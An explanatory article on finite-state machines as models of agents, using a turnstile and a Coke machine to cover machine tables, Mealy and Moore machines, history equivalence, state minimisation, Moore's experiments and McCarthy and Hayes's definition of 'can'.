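# Finite-state machines as models of agents

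## The turnstile and the drinks machine as state machines

A finite-state machine (or finite automaton) is a mathematical model of a system that is always in exactly one of a finite number of states and moves between them as it receives signals from outside. Engineers use it to describe lifts, traffic lights, combination locks and digital circuits. In the study of agency, philosophers have compared minds with these machines, and economists have made the machines play games against one another. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is, have used them to study what it takes to act, to be able to do something, to want and to believe.

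The drinks machine is an appealing example mostly because everything that matters inside it fits in a table with four entries, whereas nobody can write down everything that goes on inside the person who buys the drink. Anyone who claims that the machine wants a coin, or could have withheld the drink, has to find that fact in the table or explain where else it can be found.

### The turnstile

A coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to an underground station stays locked until someone drops a coin in the slot. One passenger can then push through, and the arms lock again. A model of the turnstile has two states, Locked and Unlocked, and two inputs, coin and push. An input is any signal the machine receives, and an output is any signal it emits, in this case a command to the latch.

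| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | coin | release the arms | Unlocked |
| Locked | push | none | Locked |
| Unlocked | coin | none (a wasted coin) | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | push | lock the arms behind the passenger | Locked |

Inserting a second coin into an open turnstile changes nothing, because the machine has no state for two prepaid passages. A designer who wanted the second coin to pay for another passage would have to add that state.

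Suppose the machine starts in Locked and receives push, coin, coin, push, push. The arms are locked, so the first push produces no output and leaves the state unchanged. The first coin releases the arms and moves the machine to Unlocked, where the second coin has no effect. The next push lets a passenger through and returns the machine to Locked, so the last push does nothing. The fourth and fifth inputs are both pushes, but their results differ only because the machine is in a different state each time. In this model, the state is the internal condition that, together with the input, determines what the machine does next.

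### The drinks machine

The other machine sells a Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It comes from the philosophy of mind. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, a chapter that first appeared in 1980, used a Coke machine to illustrate functionalism, the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. A 2010 handout from an introductory philosophy course at MIT has the whole table for a ten-cent Coke:

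| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| nickel | no output; go to S2 | emit a Coke; go to S1 |
| dime | emit a Coke; stay in S1 | emit a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

Block's description fits this table. He writes that anything in S1 goes into S2 when it receives a nickel, and that the machine takes in nickels and dimes and gives out nickels and Cokes. The dollar amounts in the same chapter do not fit. When he tries reading the two states as desires (which he does not mean literally of a Coke machine), he labels S1 "$1-desire" and S2 "$.50-desire", ten times the sums that this machine needs to complete a sale. Those labels suit a machine that sells a Coke for $1 and takes 50-cent and $1 coins, like the one described on a course page titled *Common-Sense Functionalism*. The four entries for that machine match the ones above with every amount multiplied by ten, so the mismatch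 does not affect the structure, and the ten-cent version is easier to remember.

Here is a run on five coins, starting in S1:

| Step | State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1 | nickel | none | S2 |
| 2 | S2 | dime | Coke and a nickel | S1 |
| 3 | S1 | dime | Coke | S1 |
| 4 | S1 | nickel | none | S2 |
| 5 | S2 | nickel | Coke | S1 |

The customers have put in 35 cents and received three Cokes, worth 30 cents, and a nickel in change. The money put in equals the value of the Cokes and change after every run that ends in S1, and exceeds it by five cents after every run that ends in S2. Unlike the turnstile, the drinks machine never keeps an overpayment.

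### The formal definition

Both tables have the same form. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Automaton, finite*, defines a finite automaton by three finite sets and two functions. With a start state added, and with slightly different letters, they are:

- *I*, the set of inputs
- *Q*, the set of states
- *O*, the set of outputs
- δ: *Q* × *I* → *Q*, the transition function, which gives the next state for each pair of state and input
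- λ: *Q* × *I* → *O*, the output function, which gives the output for each such pair
- *q*₁, the state in which the machine starts

For the drinks machine, *I* = {nickel, dime}, *Q* = {S1, S2}, *O* = {nothing, Coke, Coke and a nickel} and *q*₁ = S1. "Nothing" counts as an output, so λ has a value for every pair of state and input. The entry for a dime in S2 becomes δ(S2, dime) = S1 and λ(S2, dime) = Coke and a nickel.

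Time moves in steps. If *i*(*t*) is the input at step *t*, three equations determine the whole run:

*q*(1) = *q*₁

*q*(*t* + 1) = δ(*q*(*t*), *i*(*t*))

*o*(*t*) = λ(*q*(*t*), *i*(*t*))

A machine's history is the sequence of inputs it has received so far. In the equations, this history affects the output only through the present state. The function δ, which takes single inputs, can be extended to a function δ* that takes whole histories. An empty history leaves the state unchanged, and for a history *w* followed by one more input *i*, δ*(*q*, *wi*) = δ(δ*(*q*, *w*), *i*). For the turnstile, δ*(Locked, push coin coin) = Unlocked.

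The machine table is the full list of outputs and next states. In his later encyclopedia article *What is functionalism?*, Block (1996) points out that each entry in such a table amounts to two conditionals, one about the output and one about the next state. The drinks machine's table therefore amounts to eight conditionals, such as "if the machine is in S2 and receives a dime, it emits a Coke and a nickel". The names "S1" and "S2" add nothing to these eight. On Block's account, the nature of such a state is entirely relational. To be in S1 is to be in the first of two states that are related to each other, to the coins and to the Cokes as the conditionals require. A machine made of gears or transistors could satisfy them.

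A real device has to satisfy all eight conditions, including the ones about coins that nobody inserts. If a cabinet has only ever received dimes and has sold a Coke for each, its record matches the table. But it is this drinks machine only if a nickel *would* have taken it into S2, and we can't tell that from the record alone.

Running a machine table by hand before building on it can catch errors. Block's 1996 article begins with a machine that is supposed to report whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. An input of 1 in S1 produces "Odd" and a move to S2, and an input of 1 in S2 produces "Even" and a move back to S1. An input of 0 leaves the state unchanged and produces "Odd" in S1 and "Even" in S2. Block concedes that the machine errs if its first input is a 0, but writes that its answers will be correct after it has received a 1. In fact, it gives the wrong answer to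 every 0. After the inputs 1, 0 it is in S2 and outputs "Even", although it has received one 1. After 1, 1, 0 it is in S1 and outputs "Odd", although it has received two. Swapping the two outputs for 0 corrects all these errors, including the one Block noticed. His philosophical point still holds, since a faulty counter has relational states just as a working one does.

### Moore machines and Mealy machines

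The definition above describes a Mealy machine, in which the output depends on both the present state and the present input. In a Moore machine the output depends on the present state alone, so that λ: *Q* → *O*. The two-state drinks machine is a Mealy machine, because in S1 a dime produces a Coke and a nickel produces nothing.

To turn it into a Moore machine, one looks at how it arrives in each state. It arrives in S2 in only one way, with no output. It arrives in S1 sometimes with a Coke and sometimes with a Coke and a nickel, so S1 has to split into a copy for each of these outputs. One more copy serves as the start state, before anything has come out. With more readable names, the result is:

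| State | Output in this state | Next state after a nickel | Next state after a dime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready (start) | none | Half-paid | Sold |
| Half-paid | none | Sold | Sold with change |
| Sold | Coke | Half-paid | Sold |
| Sold with change | Coke and a nickel | Half-paid | Sold |

The five coins from the earlier run now take the machine from Ready through Half-paid, Sold with change, Sold and Half-paid to Sold. The outputs on arrival are nothing, a Coke and a nickel, a Coke, nothing and a Coke, exactly as before. Four states do the work of two, although three of the four lead to the same places and differ only in what they emit. (If one ignores the output of the start state, Ready can go, and three are enough.)

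The opposite conversion, from Moore to Mealy, is easier. Suppose the turnstile's output is a steady signal to the latch, "hold" in Locked and "free" in Unlocked, instead of the momentary commands in the first table. The turnstile is then a two-state Moore machine. To convert it to a Mealy machine, we label each transition with the output of the state it leads to, so a coin produces "free" from either state and a push produces "hold". This requires no new states. Whether a device is a Moore or a Mealy machine therefore depends partly on what the person describing it counts as an output.

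The conversions work if the Moore machine's output comes from the state it has just entered. If it comes from the state the machine was in when the input arrived, the response to each coin is one step late. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics says that Moore and Mealy machines turn inputs into outputs equally well only on the first convention, but one of its examples mistakenly uses the second. The example is a circuit that should output 1 at moment *t* exactly when the inputs from moment 0 through *t* contain an odd number of 1s. Its equations start the state at 0, add each input to the state (modulo 2) to get the next state, and set the output equal to the present state. The output at moment 0 is then 0 whatever the input, and at every later moment it covers the inputs only up to *t* − 1.

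### Machines with more than one possible next state

The turnstile and the drinks machine are both deterministic: each pair of state and input has exactly one next state.

A nondeterministic machine may have several possible next states for the same state and input, or none, and the model doesn't assign them probabilities. The logicians Michael Rabin and Dana Scott (1959) introduced the idea for machines that only accept or reject a sequence of inputs. Such a machine accepts a sequence if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state. A turnstile with a worn latch is nondeterministic if a coin in Locked may or may not release the arms. An observer can follow it by tracking the *set* of states it might be in: {Locked} at the start, {Locked, Unlocked} after a coin, and {Locked} again after a push. The same method converts any nondeterministic accepting machine into a deterministic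 one, though the result may need up to 2ⁿ states where the original had *n*.

Rabin's *Probabilistic automata* defines a probabilistic machine as one that, in state *s* and on input σ, has a probability *pᵢ*(*s*, σ) of going into each state *sᵢ*. The machine accepts an input sequence if the probability of ending in an accepting state is above a chosen threshold. If the worn latch releases the arms for nine coins out of ten, the arms are free with probability 0.9 after one coin and 0.99 after two coins in a row. With Unlocked as the accepting state and a threshold of 0.95, the machine accepts the sequence of two coins but rejects a single coin.

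### Origins

The model grew out of work on nerves and on switching circuits. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described networks of idealised neurons, each of which either fires or stays silent at each moment. A network of *n* such neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of firing, and the present pattern and the incoming signals determine the next one, so the network is effectively a finite-state machine. In 1955 George Mealy published a method for designing sequential circuits (circuits with memory) in the *Bell System Technical Journal*.

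Edward Moore's "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" followed in 1956. Moore imagined an experimenter who feeds inputs to a machine, watches the outputs, and tries to work out which state the machine is in. By 1960 these papers had become a shared literature, and *Some remarks on abstract machines*, published that year, cites Mealy, Moore, and Rabin and Scott together.

Rabin and Scott had meanwhile made the finite machine a mathematical subject in its own right. In their 1959 paper, they show how to decide effectively whether a machine accepts any sequence at all, whether it accepts infinitely many, and whether two machines accept exactly the same sequences. They also thought the finite machine was closer to a physical machine than Alan Turing's model, which has an unlimited tape to write on. The distinction matters for the philosophical literature because Block calls his Coke machine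 a Turing machine, although it has no tape and he adds in brackets that his definition really covers only a finite kind.

### From machine to agent

We can treat such a machine as an agent by changing little more than the vocabulary. Its inputs are observations, its outputs are actions, and its state is its memory, since the state is all that the machine carries over from one step to the next. The environment is whatever supplies the observations and receives the actions, which for the turnstile is mainly the passengers. The drinks machine in S1, for example, observes a nickel, takes the action of emitting nothing, and keeps in memory that five cents have come in. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics partly supports this reading. It calls a finite automaton a model of a system with a finite memory, and allows that living organisms may count as such systems, depending on one's point of view.

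So far, though, this is a stipulation, and a very broad one, since anything with a machine table qualifies. Even a traffic light that changes colour on a timer qualifies, although its transition function ignores its inputs. (A deterministic machine with finitely many states and no outside influence must eventually repeat a fixed cycle.) "Action" here means any output of the machine, so the label is not evidence that the traffic light acts in the way a person does.

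Words that the definition does not supply, such as "able", "desire" and "believe", are harder to apply. A locked turnstile stays shut when someone pushes without paying, but it would have opened after a coin, so one can ask whether it was able to open when pushed. After one nickel, the drinks machine is in a state where another nickel would complete a sale, and some people will want to call that state a desire for a nickel. The turnstile normally unlocks after a payment, so perhaps an unlocked turnstile believes that someone has paid, and believes it falsely when the "coin" was a metal disc of the right size and weight. The table is complete in all three cases, but it does not determine whether the extra word describes a further fact about the machine or only renames one of the entries.

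## What a state records about the past

A turnstile that has received one coin is in the Unlocked state, and so is one that has received a push and then two coins. The two will respond identically to any later sequence of coins and pushes. This suggests that a state can be defined without looking inside the machine, as a class of input histories that lead to the same responses to all future inputs.

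The reasoning is easier to follow with simpler outputs, so here the turnstile outputs nothing for a coin and either "admit" or "refuse" for a push.

### When two histories are equivalent

A machine's behaviour is the function *f* that gives the whole sequence of outputs for each history of inputs. For the turnstile, *f*(push coin coin push) is refuse, none, none, admit. Write *uw* for the history *u* followed by the inputs *w*. Later inputs cannot change outputs that have already come out, so *f*(*uw*) always begins with *f*(*u*). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Finitely-determined function* splits it accordingly:

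*f*(*uw*) = *f*(*u*) *f*ᵤ(*w*)

Here *f*ᵤ is the "remainder function", which gives the outputs that *w* produces when *u* has come before it. Two histories are equivalent if they have the same remainder function:

*u* ∼ *v* if and only if *f*ᵤ(*w*) = *f*ᵥ(*w*) for every input sequence *w*

The definition compares only the outputs that come after *u* and *v*. If it compared the complete output records *f*(*uw*) and *f*(*vw*), two histories of different lengths could never be equivalent, because their records would have different lengths. Every machine would have infinitely many classes.

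Equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same input follows both. If *u* ∼ *v*, then *ui* ∼ *vi* for any input *i*, because if a sequence *w* separated *ui* from *vi*, then *iw* would separate *u* from *v*. So the class of a history and the next input together determine the class of the longer history, which is what a transition function requires of states.

We can now derive the turnstile's two states from a rule that doesn't mention states. The turnstile admits a push exactly when the previous input was a coin, so what happens after a history depends only on its last input. All histories that end in a coin are therefore equivalent, and so are all histories that end in a push. The empty history is equivalent to those that end in a push, since a new turnstile refuses a push. These two classes are the states Unlocked and Locked, and they are distinct because the turnstile admits a push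 after any history in the first and refuses it after any history in the second.

The drinks machine also has two classes. A dime always returns the machine to S1 and each nickel switches it between the two states, so a history leads to S2 exactly when it ends in an odd number of consecutive nickels. The state does not depend on how many Cokes the machine has sold or how much money is in the cash box.

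### A turnstile that credits every coin

Suppose the operator wants each coin to buy one passage, however many coins come in before anyone pushes. After *n* coins, the turnstile should admit the next *n* pushes and refuse the one after that.

If *n* coins are followed by *n* + 1 pushes, the turnstile stays locked on the last push. If a larger number of coins, *m*, is followed by the same pushes, it opens on the last one. This holds for any two different numbers of coins, so each number has its own class. A machine with 50 states would have to end up in the same state after two different numbers of coins between 0 and 50, and from then on it would respond the same way in both cases.

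The behaviour's states are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A coin adds one, and a push subtracts one unless the credit is already 0. The only problem is that the list of states is infinite. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, automata that are allowed infinitely many states can carry out any behaviour that gives one output per input and never changes earlier outputs.

Capping the credit makes the machine finite again. If the turnstile keeps at most *k* passages in credit, its states are 0 to *k*, and it needs all *k* + 1 of them because *i* + 1 pushes distinguish a credit of *i* from any larger one. The ordinary turnstile is the case *k* = 1. A turnstile with a 16-bit counter has 65,536 states and can hold 65,535 paid passages. Once the counter is full, another coin adds no credit, just as a second coin adds none in the ordinary turnstile, but the credit is unlikely ever to reach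 that limit in practice.

### Which behaviours a finite-state agent can carry out

The crediting turnstile fails to be finite because it has too many classes of histories. In *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vardhan, a fellow of the Dovetail Research Fellowship, states the general condition for agents. A finite-state reactive agent is a Mealy machine treated as an agent. The theorem is that such an agent can carry out a deterministic behaviour *f* if and only if:

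- *f* gives exactly one action per observation
- *f* never revises past actions, so *f*(*u*) is always the beginning of *f*(*uw*)
- *f* has finitely many classes of equivalent histories

The ban on revising past actions is separate from the limit on memory. The post considers a rule that requires *n* − 1 zeros followed by a 1 for every history of *n* observations. A machine that counts to *n* can follow the rule for any single value of *n*, but no machine can follow it for both *n* = 1 and *n* = 2, because its first action would have to be 1 if the history ends after one observation and 0 if it ends after two. Unlimited memory wouldn't help, since the machine can't change an action it has already taken, although the post attributes the failure to a lack of finite memory.

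To prove the theorem from left to right, we start with a finite-state agent. It emits one action immediately at each step, so its behaviour satisfies the conditions on length and revision. If histories *u* and *v* lead to the same state, the same later observations will produce the same actions after both, so *u* ∼ *v*. There are therefore no more classes than states, so the number of classes is finite.

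For the other direction, start with a behaviour that meets all three conditions and build an agent for it. Write [*u*] for the class of *u*. The classes themselves serve as the agent's states, and the start state is the class of the empty history. The table is:

δ([*u*], *i*) = [*ui*]

λ([*u*], *i*) = *f*ᵤ(*i*)

These entries are well defined because they don't depend on which history we pick to represent a class. Equivalent histories have the same remainder function and stay equivalent when the same observation follows them. We now show by induction that the agent's output matches *f* after every history. Before any observation it has emitted nothing, which is correct. Suppose that after *u* it has emitted *f*(*u*) and is in state [*u*]. On the next observation *i* it emits *f*ᵤ(*i*), so its whole output is now *f*(*u*) *f*ᵤ(*i*), which equals *f*(*ui*), and it moves to [*ui*].

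The agent built this way is also the smallest possible, since the other half of the proof shows that no agent for *f* can have fewer states than *f* has classes. For the turnstile, the construction reproduces the familiar table, with [coin] in place of Unlocked and the class of the empty history in place of Locked.

None of this mathematics is new. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the same conditions and construction, using "words" instead of observations and actions. The post's contribution is to apply the result to agents and ask which specifications such agents can meet. The result covers only the agent's internal memory, and an agent that can leave marks in its surroundings and read them later may have more memory available.

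Vardhan's example of a behaviour that fails the test uses observations of 0 and 1. At each step, the agent must emit 1 if the number of ones observed so far, including the current observation, is a perfect square, and 0 otherwise. This rule gives one action per observation and never revises an action, but it has infinitely many classes, because any two histories of all ones with different lengths belong to different classes. Suppose the lengths are *i* and *j*, with *i* < *j*. The gaps between successive squares keep growing, so we can choose a square *N*² larger than *i* whose distance to the next square is greater than *j* − *i*. Add *N*² − *i* more ones to both histories. The shorter history then has *N*² ones, so the agent should emit 1. The longer history has *N*² + *j* − *i* ones, which lies strictly between two successive squares, so the agent should emit 0.

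One can also see where a particular machine goes wrong. Suppose a machine with ten states receives only 1s and has been correct up to the count of 25. The next square is 36, so it should emit ten zeros and then a 1. But if we include the state it was in when the zeros began, the machine has occupied a state eleven times by the end of those ten steps, so it must have repeated one. Because the input never changes, the machine is now in a loop that emits only zeros, and it will never emit another 1. Adding states only postpones the failure to a larger square.

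An agent that only has to obey a rule about the whole past does not always need this much memory. Another specification in the post allows any sequence of *n* zeros and ones that contains exactly *n*/2 ones, rounded down. An agent that alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0, meets this specification at every length. It needs only two states because it controls the sequence itself. A machine that had to *check* sequences supplied by someone else would need to track the difference between the number of ones and the number of zeros, and no finite table could do that.

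### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

The best-known version of this result concerns machines that only accept or reject. Two histories are equivalent if adding the same sequence to both always produces histories that are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. The Myhill-Nerode theorem says that a finite machine can recognise a set of sequences exactly when this equivalence has finitely many classes, and that the smallest such machine has one state per class. The theorem is named after John Myhill and Nerode (1958, *Linear automaton transformations*). In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott presented their own characterisation of the recognisable sets as a continuation of work by Nerode, Myhill and Shepherdson.

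A small example in the 2026 post is the set of sequences of 0s and 1s that never contain two 1s in a row. All sequences of 0s and 1s fall into three classes: acceptable sequences that end in 1, all other acceptable sequences (including the empty one), and sequences that contain 11. Adding a 1 makes a sequence in the first class unacceptable but leaves one in the second acceptable, so the machine must distinguish these classes. Adding more digits can't make a sequence in the third class acceptable, so the machine needs only one state for all of them, regardless of their length or where the 11 occurred.

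The two theorems count differently because only one includes the case where *w* is empty. For an accepting machine, the verdict on the history so far matters, so the comparison includes that case. A reactive agent has already emitted its action for the last observation, so only its later actions matter. Moore and Mealy machines differ in the same way, since a Moore machine's state has to determine the output that has just appeared.

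The post overlooks this in one of its examples. An agent reads a number in binary, one digit at a time, and after each digit emits the remainder when the number so far is divided by *k*. With *k* = 3 and the digits 1, 0, 1, the numbers so far are 1, 2 and 5, so the agent emits 1, 2 and 2. If the remainder is *r* and the next digit is *b*, the new remainder is the remainder of 2*r* + *b* on division by *k*. The post says the classes are always the *k* possible remainders, but this is true only for odd *k*. With *k* = 4, the remainders 1 and 3 lead to the same new remainder whichever digit comes next, because 2 + *b* and 6 + *b* differ by 4. Once the agent has emitted the 1 or the 3, it no longer needs to distinguish them, and the same is true of 0 and 2, so two states are enough. For any even *k* the agent needs *k*/2 states, while a Moore machine would need *k*.

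### Merging redundant states

A designer who starts from a table, and not from a behaviour, can easily put in more states than the machine needs. Suppose someone adds a third state to the turnstile to mark that a passenger has wasted a coin:

| State | Response to a push | Next state after a coin | Next state after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | refuse | Unlocked | Locked |
| Unlocked | admit | Overpaid | Locked |
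| Overpaid | admit | Overpaid | Locked |

Partition refinement is a method for finding redundant states. It starts with all the states in one group and splits a group whenever two of its states would respond differently to the same sequence of inputs.

In the first round, we separate states that respond differently to a single input. The machine refuses a push in Locked and admits it in the other two states, so the groups are {Locked} and {Unlocked, Overpaid}. In the next round, we check whether any input takes two members of the same group into different groups. A coin takes both Unlocked and Overpaid to Overpaid, and a push takes both to Locked, so we stop and merge the two states. The designer could learn something about the past from the label "Overpaid", but that information doesn't affect how the machine responds to any input.

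If we change one entry so that a push in Overpaid leads to Unlocked, the first round gives the same groups as before. But in the second round, a push takes Unlocked to Locked and Overpaid to Unlocked. Locked and Unlocked are in different groups, so Unlocked and Overpaid must go in separate groups too. All three states are now necessary, and the machine is the turnstile with credit capped at two.

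Two states are in the same group after *r* rounds exactly when no sequence of *r* inputs makes them produce different outputs. The process starts with one group, and every round that changes the grouping adds at least one more. Since *n* states can form at most *n* groups, the process finishes after at most *n* − 1 rounds. If we first delete the states the machine can never reach from its start state, the merged machine has one state for each class of equivalent histories, so it is the smallest machine with that behaviour.

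Engineers had a practical reason to reduce the number of states, because fewer states can mean a simpler circuit. Mealy's *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955) includes procedures for doing so and builds on earlier work by David Huffman and by Moore. The same idea can be used to compare two machines, by treating their tables as one large table and checking whether the two start states end up in the same group. When both tables are available, the method in *A Linear Algorithm for Testing Equivalence of Finite Automata* (1971) compares the machines in time at most proportional to the number of states in the larger machine times the number of inputs.

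### Moore's experiments

In the easier version of Moore's 1956 problem, the experimenter knows the machine's table but not its present state.

The number of refinement rounds determines how long a test has to be. If some input sequence separates two states of an *n*-state machine, then a sequence of at most *n* − 1 inputs does. Moore proved this limit, and the turnstile with capped credit shows that it can't be lower. With a cap of *k*, the turnstile has *k* + 1 states. Telling a credit of *k* − 1 from a credit of *k* takes *k* pushes, because the responses are the same until the last push, and a coin would only bring both credits to *k*.

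Being able to separate every pair of states is not enough to find out which state the machine is in. Imagine an inspection panel for a turnstile that holds up to two credits. It has two buttons and a lamp, and either button clears the credit:

| Credit | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lamp stays dark; credit 0 | lamp stays dark; credit 0 |
| 1 | lamp lights; credit 0 | lamp stays dark; credit 0 |
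| 2 | lamp lights; credit 0 | lamp lights; credit 0 |

Button A separates a credit of 0 from a credit of 1, button B separates 1 from 2, and either button separates 0 from 2. Even so, an inspector with one turnstile can't always find out what the credit was. If the inspector presses A first and the lamp lights, the credit was 1 or 2, and pressing B afterwards is useless because the credit is now 0. If the inspector presses B first and the lamp stays dark, the credit was 0 or 1, and it is too late to press A. With two identical turnstiles in the same state, the inspector could find out the credit by pressing A on one and B on the other.

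Moore gave a four-state machine with this property and compared the result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the panel's credit has a definite value before the test, which anyone could read by opening the cabinet.

The inspector *can* always learn the state at the end of the test. On the panel, that state is 0 whatever happened. Moore showed that for any known machine whose *n* states are all distinguishable, an experiment of at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 inputs is enough to determine the final state. The inspector keeps a list of the states the machine might now be in. While *k* candidates remain, some pair of them must give different outputs within *n* − *k* + 1 inputs, since after that many rounds of refinement there are too many groups for all *k* candidates to share one. Applying the inputs that separate this pair removes at least one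 candidate. The lengths of these sequences add up to at most 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1), which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For ten states the limit is 45 inputs. In 1957 Anatolii Karatsuba, then a student in Moscow, lowered it to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 + 1 for Moore machines, or 37 inputs for ten states, and showed that some machines need that many. His experiments are adaptive, which means that each input may depend on the outputs so far.

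In the harder version, the experimenter has no table, only a sealed box with a coin slot and a set of arms, and wants to know what kind of turnstile is inside. Suppose it starts with no credit. To tell a cap of *k* from a cap of *k* + 1, the experimenter has to insert *k* + 1 coins and then push *k* + 1 times. No shorter test works, because the two turnstiles have different credits only after the last coin, and the difference shows only when one of them runs out. Telling a cap of 50 from a cap of 51 therefore takes 102 inputs, so an experimenter who stops after 100 can't tell them apart.

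Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results and that a further experiment could distinguish from the first. For instance, a machine that has behaved like an ordinary turnstile for a million inputs could contain a counter that makes it refuse everyone from then on. A longer record of normal behaviour would not rule out a counter with a higher limit.

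An experimenter who knows that a box has at most *n* states can determine its behaviour completely with a finite number of tests, provided a button resets the box to its start state. Any two candidate machines have at most *n* states each, so combining their tables gives a machine with at most 2*n* states. If their behaviours differ at all, they therefore differ within 2*n* − 1 inputs, and the experimenter can try every sequence of that length. For a turnstile with at most three states and two inputs, there are 2⁵ = 32 sequences of five inputs. For at most ten states, the number of sequences rises to 2¹⁹, or 524,288.

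If the machine has no reset button, a single input may make part of the table unreachable, as the buttons on the inspection panel do. Moore therefore limited his result on identifying an unknown machine to machines in which some input sequence leads from any state to any other. Even a complete set of tests identifies the box only up to equivalence. The tests can establish how many classes of histories the turnstile distinguishes, but a box that also contains the useless Overpaid state would pass them too.

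## What a machine can do in its surroundings

In the examples so far, customers, passengers and experimenters have supplied a machine's inputs from outside the model. An environment can also be a finite-state machine with its own table. The agent and the environment then take each other's outputs as inputs.

### Two machines in a loop

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal take turns at the drinks machine, and each inserts one nickel per turn. Together they form an environment with three states, which differ only in whose turn it is. The drinks machine starts in S1:

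| Step | Drinks machine | Turn | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1 | Ann | none |
| 2 | S2 | Ben | Coke |
| 3 | S1 | Cal | none |
| 4 | S2 | Ann | Coke |
| 5 | S1 | Ben | none |
| 6 | S2 | Cal | Coke |

At step 7 it is Ann's turn again and the machine is in S1, as at step 1, so the sequence repeats. In each round of six steps, everyone pays ten cents and gets one Coke.

The joint state of a pair of machines consists of the state of each. If both machines are deterministic and receive no outside input, the present joint state determines the next. An agent with *n* states and an environment with *m* states have *nm* joint states, so the pair must repeat one within *nm* steps and then follow the same cycle forever. The limit can't be lower, because the drinks machine and its three customers have 2 × 3 = 6 joint states and first repeat one after exactly six steps.

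If Cal goes home, there are four joint states, but the pair uses only two. Ann always finds the machine in S1 and Ben always in S2, so Ben gets every Coke. Neither table favours Ben, and the unfairness appears only when the two machines run together.

If each machine's output in such a loop depended on the input arriving at the same step, neither could produce its output until the other had. This can't happen if at least one of them is a Moore machine. The customers here are Moore machines, because whose turn it is determines who inserts the nickel.

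A closed deterministic pair has only one future from each joint state. This might seem to mean that the drinks machine and Ann can each do only what they actually do.

### The 1969 definition of "can"

The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, had a practical reason to resist this conclusion. They wanted a program that decides what to do by comparing the results of the actions it can take. The program would be deterministic, so they needed an exact sense of "can" in which a deterministic machine has alternatives.

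They treat the world as a system of interacting automata, for instance one for each person in a room and one or more for everything else. Each is a Moore machine that sends signals to others along fixed lines. The definition has four steps:

1. Take a system *S* with no inputs from outside, and choose one machine in it, *p*.
2. Cut all of *p*'s output lines, and replace them with input lines on which we may send any signals we like.
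3. Call the result *S*ᵖ. It has the same states as *S*.
4. Let π be a condition on the states, such as "the box is under the bananas". Then *can*(*p*, π, *s*) is true if some sequence of signals on the new lines would eventually take the system from situation *s* to a state that satisfies π.

The machine *p* stays in the system after the cut. It still receives signals and changes state, but its state no longer affects anything else.

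When *S* is finite, we can always find out whether *can*(*p*, π, *s*) is true by trying every sequence of at most *N* − 1 steps, where *N* is the number of joint states. These are enough because a shortest successful sequence never visits the same joint state twice.

McCarthy and Hayes use finite-state machines to make the concept of "can" precise, and do not expect anyone to describe a real person this way. They suggest that representing a person's knowledge might take 2 to the power 10¹⁰ states, and add that we never know a person well enough to list the states.

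### The three-machine example

Their illustration has three machines, with states *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ and one output signal each:

*a*₁(*t* + 1) = *a*₁(*t*) + *s*₂(*t*)

*a*₂(*t* + 1) = *a*₂(*t*) + *s*₁(*t*) + 2*s*₃(*t*)

*a*₃(*t* + 1) = 0 if *a*₃(*t*) = 0, otherwise *a*₃(*t*) + 1

*s*₁(*t*) = 2 if *a*₁(*t*) = 0, otherwise 1

*s*₂(*t*) = 1

*s*₃(*t*) = 0 if *a*₃(*t*) = 0, otherwise 1

All three machines start in state 0. McCarthy and Hayes make three claims and leave the reader to verify them.

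- *Machine 2 will never be in state 1.* At time 0 machine 1 sends a 2 and machine 3 sends a 0, so machine 2 goes to state 2. Machine 1 is now in state 1 and sends a 1 at every later step, while machine 3 keeps sending 0. Machine 2 therefore runs through 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and skips 1.
- *Machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1.* Cut machine 1's output line and send a 1 at time 0. Machine 2 goes to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.
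- *Machine 3 cannot put machine 2 in state 1.* Cut machine 3's output line instead. Machine 1 still sends its 2 at time 0, so machine 2 goes to at least 2, and it can never decrease after that.

All three claims are correct, but the third depends on which signals the cut line may carry. If we could send −1 on machine 3's line at time 0, machine 2 would stay in state 0. Sending 0 on the same line at time 1 would then let machine 1's signal move machine 2 to state 1. McCarthy (2000) rules this out in a later version of the example by stating that states and signals are natural numbers. He also adds a short reason for each claim, but in the third he mistakenly writes that machine 1's output puts machine 2 in state 1 at time 1. By the equations, it puts machine 2 in state 2.

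Another flaw in the example is that its machines are not finite. As printed, their states are integers with no upper limit, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ grow forever. This looks like a notational convenience. In *Notes on Automata and Artificial Intelligence* (1975), McCarthy recommends writing states as integers and giving the transition function by arithmetic formulas, because tables become impractical for any real device.

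This is easy to repair, because machines 1 and 3 only need to distinguish 0 from everything else, and machine 2 only needs the states 0, 1 and "2 or more". That leaves 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 joint states, and all three claims still hold.

### A visitor who has not paid

The Moore version of the turnstile sends "hold" to the latch in the Locked state and "free" in the Unlocked state. We couple it to two other machines, a visitor and a station. The visitor has a single state, in which it pushes at every step and never pays. The station tracks whether the visitor is outside or inside and whether a coin has come in. The visitor gets inside if it pushes while the turnstile is sending "free".

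Left alone, this system never changes. The turnstile is locked, the visitor pushes, and the turnstile stays locked. Cutting one machine's output line at a time gives these answers:

| Output line we cut | Can it get the visitor inside? | Can it get the visitor inside with no coin paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Turnstile's | yes, by sending "free" | yes, by sending "free" |
| Visitor's | yes, by sending a coin and then a push | no |

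The turnstile can let in a visitor who has not paid, although under its rules it never does. The visitor can get in only by paying, because the turnstile's rules remain in force when we cut the visitor's line.

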